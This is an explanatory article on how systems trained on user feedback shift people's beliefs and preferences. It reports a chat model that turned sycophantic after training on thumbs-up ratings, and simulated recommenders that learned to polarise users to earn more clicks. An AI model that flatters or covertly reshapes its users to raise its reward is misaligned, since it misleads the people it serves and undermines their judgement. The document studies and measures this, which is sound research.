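# How systems that optimise on user feedback change what people believe and choose

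## Systems that learn from users' responses

A feedback-optimised system chooses content or replies for people, observes how they respond, and updates itself to get more of the responses its designers reward, such as clicks, minutes of viewing or thumbs-up ratings. Social media feeds, news sites, video services and chat assistants commonly use such systems. These responses give little direct evidence of what people believe or want, but the material that prompts them can change both.

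People who claim that these systems influence their users may mean that the systems can influence people at all, that optimising on users' responses makes the systems more influential, or that the influence lasts. Each claim needs its own evidence. A poster can change minds without any optimisation, and an optimised feed can change what someone watches tonight but have no effect a month later.

### The cycle of choosing, observing and updating

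Every feedback-optimised system follows a policy, a rule for choosing what to show or say based on its records about the user. The system repeatedly applies the policy, records the user's response, and changes the policy to make the rewarded response more likely. The feedback signal is the recorded response that serves as the reward.

The simplest algorithm for running this cycle is a bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to spend some coins finding out which pays best and the rest playing that one. Similarly, a bandit algorithm repeatedly picks among options such as headlines or adverts, learns from each result, and balances trying options against using the best one so far. A contextual bandit also uses facts about the user, which can include past activity, demographic details and location, according to the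 survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012). *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) described one that picked a news article for each visitor and adjusted its later picks according to whether visitors clicked, to maximise total clicks. It drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context.

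A recommender selects and ranks existing items for a user. It can also be a bandit, since "recommender" describes a system's job and "bandit" describes how it learns. When a viewer finishes a cookery clip on a video service, the recommender lines up several more, and the viewer's next clicks and viewing time alter the ranking on the following visit. An item that nobody sees gets no feedback, as *The Use of Bandit Algorithms in Intelligent Interactive Recommender Systems* (2021) notes of Yahoo!'s news page. A recommender that serves only known interests therefore gets no feedback on what else the viewer might have liked. Zhang, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage Neural Contextual Bandits for Personalised News Recommendation*, argue that this neglect of exploration produces biased feedback loops and worse recommendations in the long run.

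Developers can train a language model by the same cycle, although it composes its replies instead of choosing them from a fixed stock. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Developers give the model a prompt, the model writes responses, and reward signals rate them on such things as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. For an update released in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

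### Adapting to one user and adapting to everyone

"The system adapts to its users" can describe three processes that work on different timescales and affect different people.

A system can adapt to a user within a session without any lasting change to its policy. A chat assistant takes the whole conversation as input to each new reply, so a user who objects to an answer may get a softer one next. A feed can stop showing football clips after the user skips three of them. This adaptation ends with the session unless the system stores something from it.

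A system needs that store to adapt across sessions. The store may be a history of clicks, a profile of inferred interests, or notes an assistant keeps about a person and rereads in later sessions. Two users who type the same question can then get different answers because of what each did last month.

When developers retrain a model on feedback, they pool the responses of many users and change the policy itself, so the new policy also serves people who never gave feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an updated model in two days. The model was noticeably more sycophantic, tending to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Users encountered this behaviour even though any one person's thumbs-up had counted for almost nothing in the training. OpenAI had also changed its handling of memory in the update, and it considered feedback and memory separately when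 it looked for causes. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem. It also found that memory had made the effects worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The important distinction for an individual user is between closed and open loops. A loop is closed if the system's next choice depends on that user's earlier responses, and open otherwise. Adaptation within or across sessions closes the loop. Retraining alone can leave it open, as when someone reads a headline once that was selected by thousands of other people's clicks. Most persuasion experiments with language models test only a narrow range of these cases. The researchers write the model's instructions in advance, a participant talks to the model for a few minutes, and nobody retrains it on the participant's reactions.

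### Belief, attitude, preference and choice

A belief is what a person thinks is true or likely, and researchers measure it by a stated probability or a degree of agreement. An attitude is a person's evaluation of a policy, group or person. A preference is what a person wants, and a choice is which of the available options the person takes. For example, a resident may think it 70% likely that a proposed cycle lane would reduce accidents (belief), but oppose it because it removes parking (attitude), like cycling better than driving (preference), and take the car this morning because it is raining (choice). New accident figures could raise the 70% to 90% without changing the other three, while a dry morning would change only the choice.

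The distinction between what users choose and what they believe or want matters because a feedback signal usually records choices. A click is a choice among the options on the screen, and a system can raise clicks by changing those options without changing the user's beliefs or wants. It is therefore unsafe to infer a change of mind from a rise in clicks, and just as unsafe to infer from unchanged behaviour that users still think the same, since people can change their minds without acting differently.

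*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in both attitudes and behaviour in 14,779 British adults. Language models talked with participants for about seven minutes on average and tried to persuade them to sign a real petition. In the larger of two studies, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. The versions of the treatment that changed attitudes most were not those that changed behaviour most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other study. Of those eight strategies, instructing the models to supply information about the issue was among the best at raising support but the worst at getting signatures.

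With 15 and eight data points, only correlations above roughly 0.5 and 0.7, respectively, would have been statistically significant, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. The separation is more plausible, though, because the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who had not supported the cause, and the effects on signing among people who already had. Somebody who moves from hostile to lukewarm still has no reason to sign, while a supporter who had not yet signed can do so without changing their opinion.

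Studies label their outcomes differently, which makes them harder to compare. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran experiments on policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and compared conversations with a model against static information cards. They report "belief change" in all three domains. But in the health task, participants rated which of two fictitious food supplements they preferred, which is a preference in the sense used here, and the policy task measured something closer to an attitude. The health ratings differed significantly between the experimental groups, but participants' willingness to act, by giving up bonus money for a trial of the supplement or consulting an adviser about it, did not.

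### Persuasion and manipulation

Few people object to the influence of a good teacher or a public health campaign. The usual worry is manipulation, which people define in different ways.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wanted a notion of manipulation that could apply even when a system's designers never meant to manipulate anyone. They drew four elements from earlier definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. For example, making a user's habits more predictable may make it easier to keep that user watching. The system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective, rather than hitting on the influence by chance. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware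 of how the system is trying to change them. On one proposal they discuss, harm means that the person would have been better off on balance without the system's action.

Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion mainly in being covert. Carroll and colleagues define persuasion as influence that a person knows about and meaningfully assents to, and coercion as influence that the person knows about but does not assent to. Manipulation, in their account, is at least partly hidden from the person. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative dialogues with language models, similarly distinguishes open advocacy, which a listener can judge on its merits, from covert optimisation for an objective that the user has no reason to suspect.

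Other researchers use "persuasion" as the wider word. Akbulut and colleagues apply it to any influence directed at a person's beliefs or behaviour, and treat manipulation as the harmful part that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. The opposite of manipulation is then rational persuasion, which uses facts and sound argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same pair of terms and acknowledges that harmful manipulation is difficult to distinguish from legitimate influence. Some evaluations do not attempt the distinction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, counts any significant shift of opinion as "successful persuasion and manipulation", so a success rate on that definition measures how often opinions changed, not whether the means were fair.

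The hardest dispute about feedback-optimised systems is whether manipulation requires intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* imagines an algorithm that tries variations of a platform's interface and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour. It could easily end up with tricks that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One answer is that manipulation doesn't require intent, and the opposite answer is that it does, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate. Some philosophers take a middle position and say that technology can manipulate in a looser sense. Others say that manipulation consists in carelessness about how an influence works, either in the system's operation or on the part of a designer who took too little care over what the algorithm would find. Carroll and colleagues see problems with both requiring intent and leaving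 it out. Nobody agrees on how to measure intent in a machine, but a definition without it would include a system that did something covert and harmful once, by accident, while trying out options, and bandit algorithms try out options all the time.

The view that manipulation must be covert also has counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation, though all three are hard to miss. Requiring only that the manipulator's aim be hidden would still exclude a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the aim is obvious. With software, it is also unclear what a user would have to know before an influence stopped being covert, since many people know that an algorithm orders their feed but very few could say what it rewards.

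Accuracy does not settle the matter either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of frightening a friend out of flying with true stories of recent crashes. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines a milder case, in which a speaker argues for something true and justified but deliberately leaves out a correct fact for fear that it would mislead the listener. A recommender leaves out almost everything it could show, though it usually isn't arguing for anything.

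Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always wrongs the person by disrespecting their reasoning, whether or not the outcome is bad. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can distinguish harmful from harmless influence without a political argument about which changes in people are good. Researchers can measure how much a system influences people before anyone settles what to call that influence.

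### A worked example with two headlines

In this made-up example, a town's tap water is safe, and a news site has two headlines for the story, one accurate and one misleading. Readers rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the water is to be safe. On average, the accurate headline moves its readers' ratings 2 points towards the truth, and the misleading one moves its readers' ratings 3 points away.

If the site shows each headline to half of its readers, the average movement is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, or 0.5 points away from the truth. If the site instead uses a bandit algorithm with clicks as the reward, the misleading headline is eventually shown 90% of the time because it gets more clicks, and the accurate one 10%. The average movement is then 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.5, or 2.5 points away from the truth.

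The effect of optimising for clicks is the difference between those two policies, a shift of 2 points away from the truth. The misleading headline takes off 3 points and the headlines differ by 5, but neither figure measures this effect. The effect is an induced shift, meaning the part of a change that would not have occurred under a stated comparison policy. The comparison policy has to be stated because the size of the shift depends on it.

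| Comparison policy | Average movement under it | Click optimiser relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.5 points away from the truth | 2 points further away |
| Always the accurate headline | 2 points towards the truth | 4.5 points further away |
| Always the misleading headline | 3 points away from the truth | 0.5 points closer |

Against an editor who always ran the misleading headline, the same bandit would look like an improvement.

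The bandit did not record beliefs. It pushed readers away from the truth only because the headline that misled them also drew more clicks. If the accurate headline had drawn more clicks and taken the 90% share, beliefs would have moved an average of 1.5 points towards the truth, and optimisation would have helped by 2 points. If both headlines had moved beliefs equally, optimising between them would not have changed the average, however large their effect.

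The arithmetic assumes that each headline has the same average effect whoever sees it. A contextual bandit can make this assumption false, because it would show the misleading headline mainly to the readers most likely to click on it. If those readers are also quicker to believe it, their average loss might be 4 points instead of 3. Beliefs would then move 3.4 points away from the truth overall, with the two headlines still shown in a 90 to 10 proportion.

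## How rewarding a response can lead a system to change the user

In the tap-water example, a bandit changed readers' beliefs, but the calculation did not include what those readers did afterwards. Readers frightened by a misleading headline may click on more headlines about water the next week, and the site then gets clicks partly because it changed them. A system that maximises its reward over many rounds can gain from changing people in this way as well as from learning what they already like.

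### The user as part of the environment

Researchers usually describe this situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. In each round the system takes an action and collects a reward, and the state may change. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward in the first round. For a recommender, the action is the item on display, the reward is a click or a minute of viewing, and the state includes the user. The system's actions can therefore change the user's tastes in ways that lead to more reward, just as a robot's actions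 change its position in a navigation problem.

In a made-up example, a recommender shows a user one of two items in each of five rounds, with no discounting of later rewards. Item A gives a reward of 0.5 each time and leaves the user unchanged. Item B gives 0.4 the first time and 0.8 each time after that, because seeing it once changes the user. A system that counts only the current round shows A every time, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, and gets 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. A system that plans ahead compares the totals, shows B every time, and gets 0.4 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.6. B is ahead after two rounds, and even if later rewards were discounted, it would win over five rounds with any discount factor above about 0.25. The reward function counts clicks the same way whether the system served an existing taste or created a new one.

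Real recommenders record clicks but cannot observe users' interests directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that such systems still have an incentive to change those interests. Their causal diagram includes the user's interests as a variable the system does not observe. A recommendation can lead to reward directly, when the user clicks on it, or indirectly, when it changes the user's interests and therefore what they click on later. User tampering is their term for cases where a system has both the means and an incentive to shift those interests. A system exploits tampering if its learned policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on the user's later interests.

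To see whether a system would learn to change its user, Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. In each run, it made 30 recommendations to one simulated user, each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing items and a 10% chance for the others. The researchers added a rule that items from the opposing side make users more likely to click on items from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

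With left-wing users, the trained recommender showed left-wing and centrist items for roughly the first quarter of the run, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing items, which these users seldom clicked on. It then returned to left-wing items, which the users, now more partisan, clicked on more often. Based on the starting probabilities, each right-wing item lost about 0.3 expected clicks with a strong-left user, and each later left-wing item could bring in up to 0.35 more than before. Tampering appeared with four of the five simulated users, all but the centrist. The researchers chose simple Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The deep-learning versions in recent recommender research might instead reach a decent policy that does not tamper.

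### Shifts without planning

A system can change its users even if it optimises only for reward in the current round. Suppose a bandit estimates the value of items A and B by their average reward so far. After one trial, B's average is 0.4 and the bandit favours A. But if it happens to try B again and the reward is 0.8, B's average rises to 0.6 and the bandit settles on B. The reward rose because the bandit's exploration had changed the user, and settling on B was the correct response to the changed user.

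Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyse a case that does not even need exploration. They represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1, in a space whose dimensions might be film genres. The user's affinity for an item is the inner product of the two arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Each recommendation pulls the user towards an item they like and pushes them away from one they dislike:

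new preference = old preference + η × affinity × item, rescaled to length 1

Here η sets how impressionable the user is. If the system keeps recommending one item to a user who likes it even slightly, the user's preference converges on that item. With η = 0.1 and a starting affinity of 0.5, the affinity reaches 0.83 after ten rounds and 0.97 after twenty. The total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, so almost any recommender does well. High ratings are poor evidence that the system has found what its users wanted, because users come to want what they are shown. If there are fewer items than users, people who began with different tastes also end up bunched around the same items, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

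In this model, keeping a user's preferences unchanged takes deliberate effort. If the system shows only one item, the user's taste shifts towards it, even if that item was the closest match to begin with. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a suitable random mix of items, whose effects on the user's taste balance out, can keep preferences roughly constant. The proof requires a varied enough set of items and a user who becomes less impressionable over time.

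Repeated retraining can also restore an incentive that designers thought they had removed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner would not pick it up, even with unlimited training. Making a system count only its current reward should hide the incentive to change users, because the benefit comes in later rounds. The researchers tested this with a small game in which cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. Such a learner should not cooperate, and the basic version almost never did.

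They then added an outer loop that trained many learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations often came to cooperate, although no single learner looked ahead. A learner that was cooperating had probably cooperated in the previous round too, which raised its score, so the loop copied it. Even without an outer loop, Q-learners set to ignore the future kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because they credited the current action with reward that the previous one had earned. A company that tries several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most viewing time is running a similar outer loop, even if each version only predicts the next click.

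Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which users grew more interested in a topic whenever the system put it at the top, and were more likely to return the more they liked the top story. The outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in both individual interests and the mix of users. This extra shift appeared only among learners with more than 60% accuracy, so the weaker ones seem not to have learned to cause it. The change in the mix of users matters for measurement because a feed can raise its average click rate without changing anyone's mind, by driving away the people who click least. The researchers tried to remove the extra shift by rotating learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small game but failed in the news recommender.

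In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated periodic retraining of recommenders, using the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Simulated users took recommended items with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for themselves. At any given adoption rate, each user's consumption became less varied over time, with every recommender and in both datasets. This happened even though users with higher adoption rates could appear to have more varied consumption at the end of the simulation.

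Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in variety is illusory, but that depends on the comparison. Comparing different adoption rates at the same date isolates the effect of stronger recommendation. The fall in variety over time also includes any narrowing that users' independent choices would have produced, and 40% of the items they considered on their own came from their past favourites. The study measures what people consume, so it does not show whether their tastes or beliefs changed.

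### Measuring and penalising the shift

If designers could predict how a policy would change its users, they could reject it before deployment or train it to change them less. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated users.

In their simulation, preferences and items are both directions on a circle, and engagement is higher the closer an item is to the user's preference. A user who sees a display of items picks one at random, with better odds for items that are common in the display or match the user's preferences. The user then expects future displays to resemble the current one, and tends to adopt preferences that those displays would satisfy. Users start with preferences around 130°. The researchers made users choose most predictably when their preferences are near 270°, which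 allows more engagement there, and added a weaker version of this effect at 80°. The recommender can therefore increase engagement by changing users' preferences.

A real recommender would not know these rules, so the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and picked over ten rounds. The network inferred users' preferences and predicted how those preferences would change under a new policy, almost as well as an exact calculation from the true rules. The researchers had to assume in advance how preferences lead to choices, but the method still worked when that assumption was somewhat wrong.

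Carroll and colleagues judged preference shifts against two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed under a recommender that showed random items. They used the random recommender as a stand-in for having no recommender, and called the shifts under it natural preference shifts. They scored the items users chose under a policy by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by their natural ones. The penalty grows with the gap between the first score and each of the other two. With the weights they chose, training with the penalty amounts to maximising the unweighted sum of all three scores.

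The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs, for policies trained and evaluated with the true user rules.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted, no penalty | Planning, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Planning, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural (random recommender) | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
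| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The planning policy without a penalty gets the most engagement, 7.49, but its items score slightly below zero when judged by users' initial preferences. An engagement dashboard would show only the 7.49. The short-sighted policy has a smaller gap, scoring 5.71 on engagement and 1.99 by initial preferences.

With the penalty, the planning policy scores 6.21 by users' initial preferences and 5.28 by their current ones. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which a company might well refuse to accept. The high sum of 16.05 is also less impressive because the penalised policy was maximising that sum. Users' preferences still changed under the penalty, since otherwise the two scores would have been equal. The penalty rewards showing items that users would have liked at the start, and a policy can do that even while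 their tastes change.

The method still worked when the researchers replaced the true rules with the neural network's estimates during training. The resulting penalised policy had a sum of 15.52 under the true rules, against 3.36 without the penalty. The network was less reliable for flagging bad policies. It ranked the policies correctly but overestimated the scores of the worst ones. For example, it estimated a score of 2.05 by natural preferences for the unpenalised planning policy in the table, when the true score was −1.09.

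### What the simulations assume

These results are not evidence about people, because the simulated users follow rules that the researchers wrote, and these rules conflict. When a feed shows a right-wing article to a left-wing reader, the reader becomes more interested in such articles in the news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, but more likely to click on left-wing ones in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans. Dean and Morgenstern also discuss boredom, which would make readers less interested in whatever they had seen most, but leave it out of their model. A planning system would learn a different strategy in each case.

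*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains that researchers can take such rules from existing theories or learn them from data. Kasirzadeh and Evans based theirs on studies of social media users, but call their version greatly simplified. Learning the rules from data doesn't remove the problem, because different preferences can produce the same clicks.

Krueger and colleagues say that they built their news recommender simulation so that users would shift, and that the finding is how much the training method adds. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting need be like that. For a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained recommenders with rewards that deliberately encouraged manipulation. Sparr says the work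 isn't meant to prove that such tampering happens or is even possible with current methods. The simulations do show that if users have the assumed weakness, ordinary reward maximisation can lead a system to exploit it, even if nobody intended that.

### Which preferences should count

The penalty in the 2022 simulation is based on initial and natural preferences, which were chosen as reasonable standards, not necessarily correct ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whether any standard is correct. In one of their examples, Alice tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now. But if it had spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health, following the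 new instruction would reward it for having changed her mind.

Even in the five-round example, whether A or B is better depends on the standard. Showing B throughout is worth 3.6 by the preferences the user has in each round. It is worth 4.0 (5 × 0.8) by the user's final preferences, but only 2.0 (5 × 0.4) by the initial ones, which is less than A's 2.5. The strongest argument for using final preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. But that standard also gives the system the most freedom to manipulate, since the user's earlier objections don't count. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training language models on people's ratings resembles using final preferences, because raters judge a reply after reading it.

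Optimising for a user's initial preferences seems safer, since nothing the system does can alter them, but there are two objections. The first is lock-in. If someone already believes conspiracy theories and wants more of them, the system will keep supplying them, and may pull the person back if they begin to doubt. The second is that satisfying an initial preference can itself change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate living as one. A system that scores everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

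Judging a system by a person's natural preferences, the ones they would have had without the system, permits some change. But it gives the system no credit for improving on those preferences, which is the point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. It can also reproduce the poet's problem, because his ambition is natural. Forbidding all influence would avoid this, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, the system could then do nothing. Their own proposal allows influence only if, by every set of preferences the person could come to have, it leaves them at least as well off as doing nothing would. When those preferences conflict sharply, this can also leave inaction as the only option. They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence people would object to or is too cautious to be useful.

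Making the system short-sighted doesn't settle the dispute either. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases where preferences can change only once and irreversibly, that a system with a long enough horizon has an incentive to influence the user whenever the changed user yields a higher average reward. Items A and B meet this condition, since 0.8 exceeds 0.5. But a longer horizon can also remove the incentive to show clickbait, which earns clicks at once but loses users' trust later. A system that ignores later rewards has no reason to avoid it.

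In another example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate beforehand and welcome afterwards. Most people would go by his earlier preferences. But the same numbers could apply to a system that introduces him to something he comes to value, and then many would go by his later ones. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not identify the right standard. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

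### Removing the incentive

Designers might avoid part of this dispute by training the system so that it gains nothing from changing the user. Farquhar and colleagues propose this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They start with a causal model of how actions lead to reward, and mark part of it, such as the user's preferences, as a delicate state that the system should not use as a means. In training, the system gets credit only for effects on reward that follow permitted paths, calculated as if the delicate state took the values it would naturally have had, whatever the system does.

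In the five-round example, the training calculation would hold the user's preferences at their starting point. B would then earn 0.4 in every round, and the system would choose A even with a long horizon. The real user would react to B as before, but the system's score would no longer include the gain from that reaction.

A system without an incentive to change people can still change them. If showing B had given a reward of 0.6 at the start, the system would have shown it for that reward alone, and the user would still have changed. Krueger and colleagues think having no incentive either way is sometimes an advantage, because a system with an incentive to preserve preferences would resist changes that come from good arguments or evidence. The lack of an incentive is somewhat reassuring if the side effects are random or mild, but in Dean and Morgenstern's model, a system with no plan to change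 its users still draws them steadily towards whatever it shows.

The approach also depends on knowing what the user's preferences would have been without the system. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise this problem about a related proposal to reward a recommender according to a model of the user's tastes instead of the user's clicks. If a user becomes interested in politics independently and the model misses it, the recommender will keep withholding political articles that the user now wants. If the model instead learns from the user's clicks, it may treat a change caused by the recommender as a natural one.

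## Measuring a change in belief and tracing it to the algorithm

In a simulation, researchers can look up what each user wants at every step. With real people, they have to measure beliefs indirectly and estimate what those beliefs would have been under a different policy.

### The induced shift and its baseline

Let B(π) be the belief that a person would report on a given date if the system had followed policy π until then. The induced shift is

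induced shift = E[B(optimised policy)] − E[B(comparison policy)]

where E means the average over everyone in the study. Starting beliefs cancel out, because they are the same under both policies. In the tap-water example, with the even split as the comparison, it is −2.5 − (−0.5) = −2. Attitudes and preferences fit the same formula.

Nobody can observe this difference for one person, because each person experiences only one of the policies. Researchers therefore assign people to policies at random and compare the group averages. An average can hide large changes in opposite directions. If a feed raises half of its users' ratings by 10 points and lowers the other half's by 10, the induced shift is zero even though everyone has changed, so the spread of beliefs is also worth comparing.

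The comparison policy determines which question an experiment answers. The table below gives made-up figures for readers' average estimate, after a month, of how likely it is that their water is safe. Under the optimised feed, the average is 60.

| Comparison policy | Average belief | Induced shift | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure to the service | 70 | −10 | What does using the service do, compared with whatever people do instead? |
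| Random items from the same stock | 68 | −8 | What does selecting the items do? |
| Chronological order | 66 | −6 | What does the optimised ranking do that newest-first order would not? |
| Frozen policy | 63 | −3 | What does a further month of learning from responses do? |

Comparing users with people who had no exposure to a service can test whether it influences people at all, but much of the effect may come from the stories themselves rather than from how the algorithm selects them. Random selection, one of the baselines that Carroll and colleagues used, holds the stock of stories fixed, but it isn't neutral because a stock full of misleading stories produces a misleading feed. A company could realistically adopt chronological order, but this favours whoever posts most often. Comparison with a frozen policy isolates the effect of continued learning, but the frozen policy keeps everything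 the system learned before the freeze. Earlier optimisation may therefore have had a large effect even if the measured shift relative to a frozen policy is small.

To find out whether an influence lasts, researchers can give both groups the same feed, or no feed, for a few weeks and then measure the shift again.

### Ways of measuring beliefs

The simplest way to measure a change in belief is to ask people for a rating before and after exposure. In *The Value of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) describe a plan to do this on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. For each user, they would take the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and sort them into groups of three with similar predictions. One film from each group, chosen at random, would stay hidden. Another would appear only in survey questions, and the third could appear both in the questions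 and among the site's top recommendations. Users would look at a film's poster, then report what rating they expected to give it and how certain they were on a five-point scale.

Asking users about a film also draws their attention to it, so the study includes films that appear only in questions. If users watch these more often than the hidden films, the question alone had an effect. The effect of a recommendation on beliefs is the change for recommended films minus the change for films that users were only asked about. Aridor and colleagues planned to keep the predictions for unseen films fixed during the study, to measure the influence of recommendations without the effect of further learning.

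Before-and-after ratings can be biased if participants guess the study's purpose. Someone who rates the safety of tap water, reads an article about it and rates it again can easily work out what the researcher is looking for, and may adjust the second rating to fit. Researchers can hide the question among others, or skip the first rating for a random half of participants and see whether the results differ.

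Regression to the mean can also look like a change in belief, especially when researchers select people with extreme views. Ratings contain some noise, so people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. If the average rating is 50 and the correlation between repeated ratings is 0.7, people who first answer 80 will average 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 71 the second time, a drop of 9 points without any change of mind. A randomly assigned comparison group shows the same drop, so subtracting its change removes the problem.

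Researchers can also pay people for accurate probabilities. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a person who reports probability p receives £1 × (1 − (p − x)²), where x is 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true would earn an average of £0.79 by reporting 70%, £0.75 by reporting 50% and £0.70 by reporting 100%, so people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. The method only works for questions with checkable answers, so it can't measure most attitudes. Payment can also prompt people to look the answer up, and people who dislike risk may report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe.

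Real choices, such as buying a water filter, are harder to fake than ratings. But an optimised feed that advertises filters may increase sales without changing anyone's beliefs about the water. Offering both groups the same options at the end of the study reduces this problem.

Researchers need delayed follow-ups to support any claim about lasting influence, and the main threat to those follow-ups is dropout. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 50 rate the water's safety at 40 and 50 rate it at 60, for an average of 50. If 20 of the more worried people skip the follow-up survey, the average among the rest is (30 × 40 + 50 × 60) / 80 = 52.5, although nobody has changed their mind. Equal dropout rates in the groups being compared don't guarantee a fair comparison, because different kinds of people may have left each one. Researchers do best to follow up everyone they assigned to a group,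 including people who have stopped using the service.

### Why a bandit's own records mislead

A company that runs a bandit already has a large record of responses, but a simple average of them can be a badly wrong estimate of a message's average effect. Suppose a site has 100 regular readers and 100 occasional readers. Its bandit shows a message to each regular reader with probability 0.8 and to each occasional reader with probability 0.2. The message moves regular readers' beliefs by 10 points and occasional readers' by 0. About 80 regular and 20 occasional readers see it, so their average change is (80 × 10 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 8 points. If all 200 readers had seen it, the average would have been 5.

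Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each response by the probability that the person would see the message:

weighted mean = (1/T) × the sum of Y/e over everyone who saw the message

T is the number of people, including those who did not see the message, Y is a person's response, and e is that person's probability of seeing the message. Among those who saw it, each regular reader counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each occasional reader as 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted mean is (80 × 10/0.8 + 20 × 0/0.2) / 200 = 5, which is the true average.

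A bandit algorithm's recorded averages can be too low even when all the readers are alike. Suppose a message works on half of the people who see it, and a system shows it to one person, then to a second only if it worked on the first. Half of the time the message fails on the first person and its recorded success rate is 0. A quarter of the time it works twice and the rate is 1, and in the remaining quarter it works once in two trials and the rate is 0.5. The average recorded rate is 0.375, although the true rate is 0.5. This happens because an early success leads to another trial, which tends to correct a rate that is too high, but an early failure ends the trials before a rate that is too low can be corrected. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) describes the same downward bias in the averages of bandit algorithms generally.

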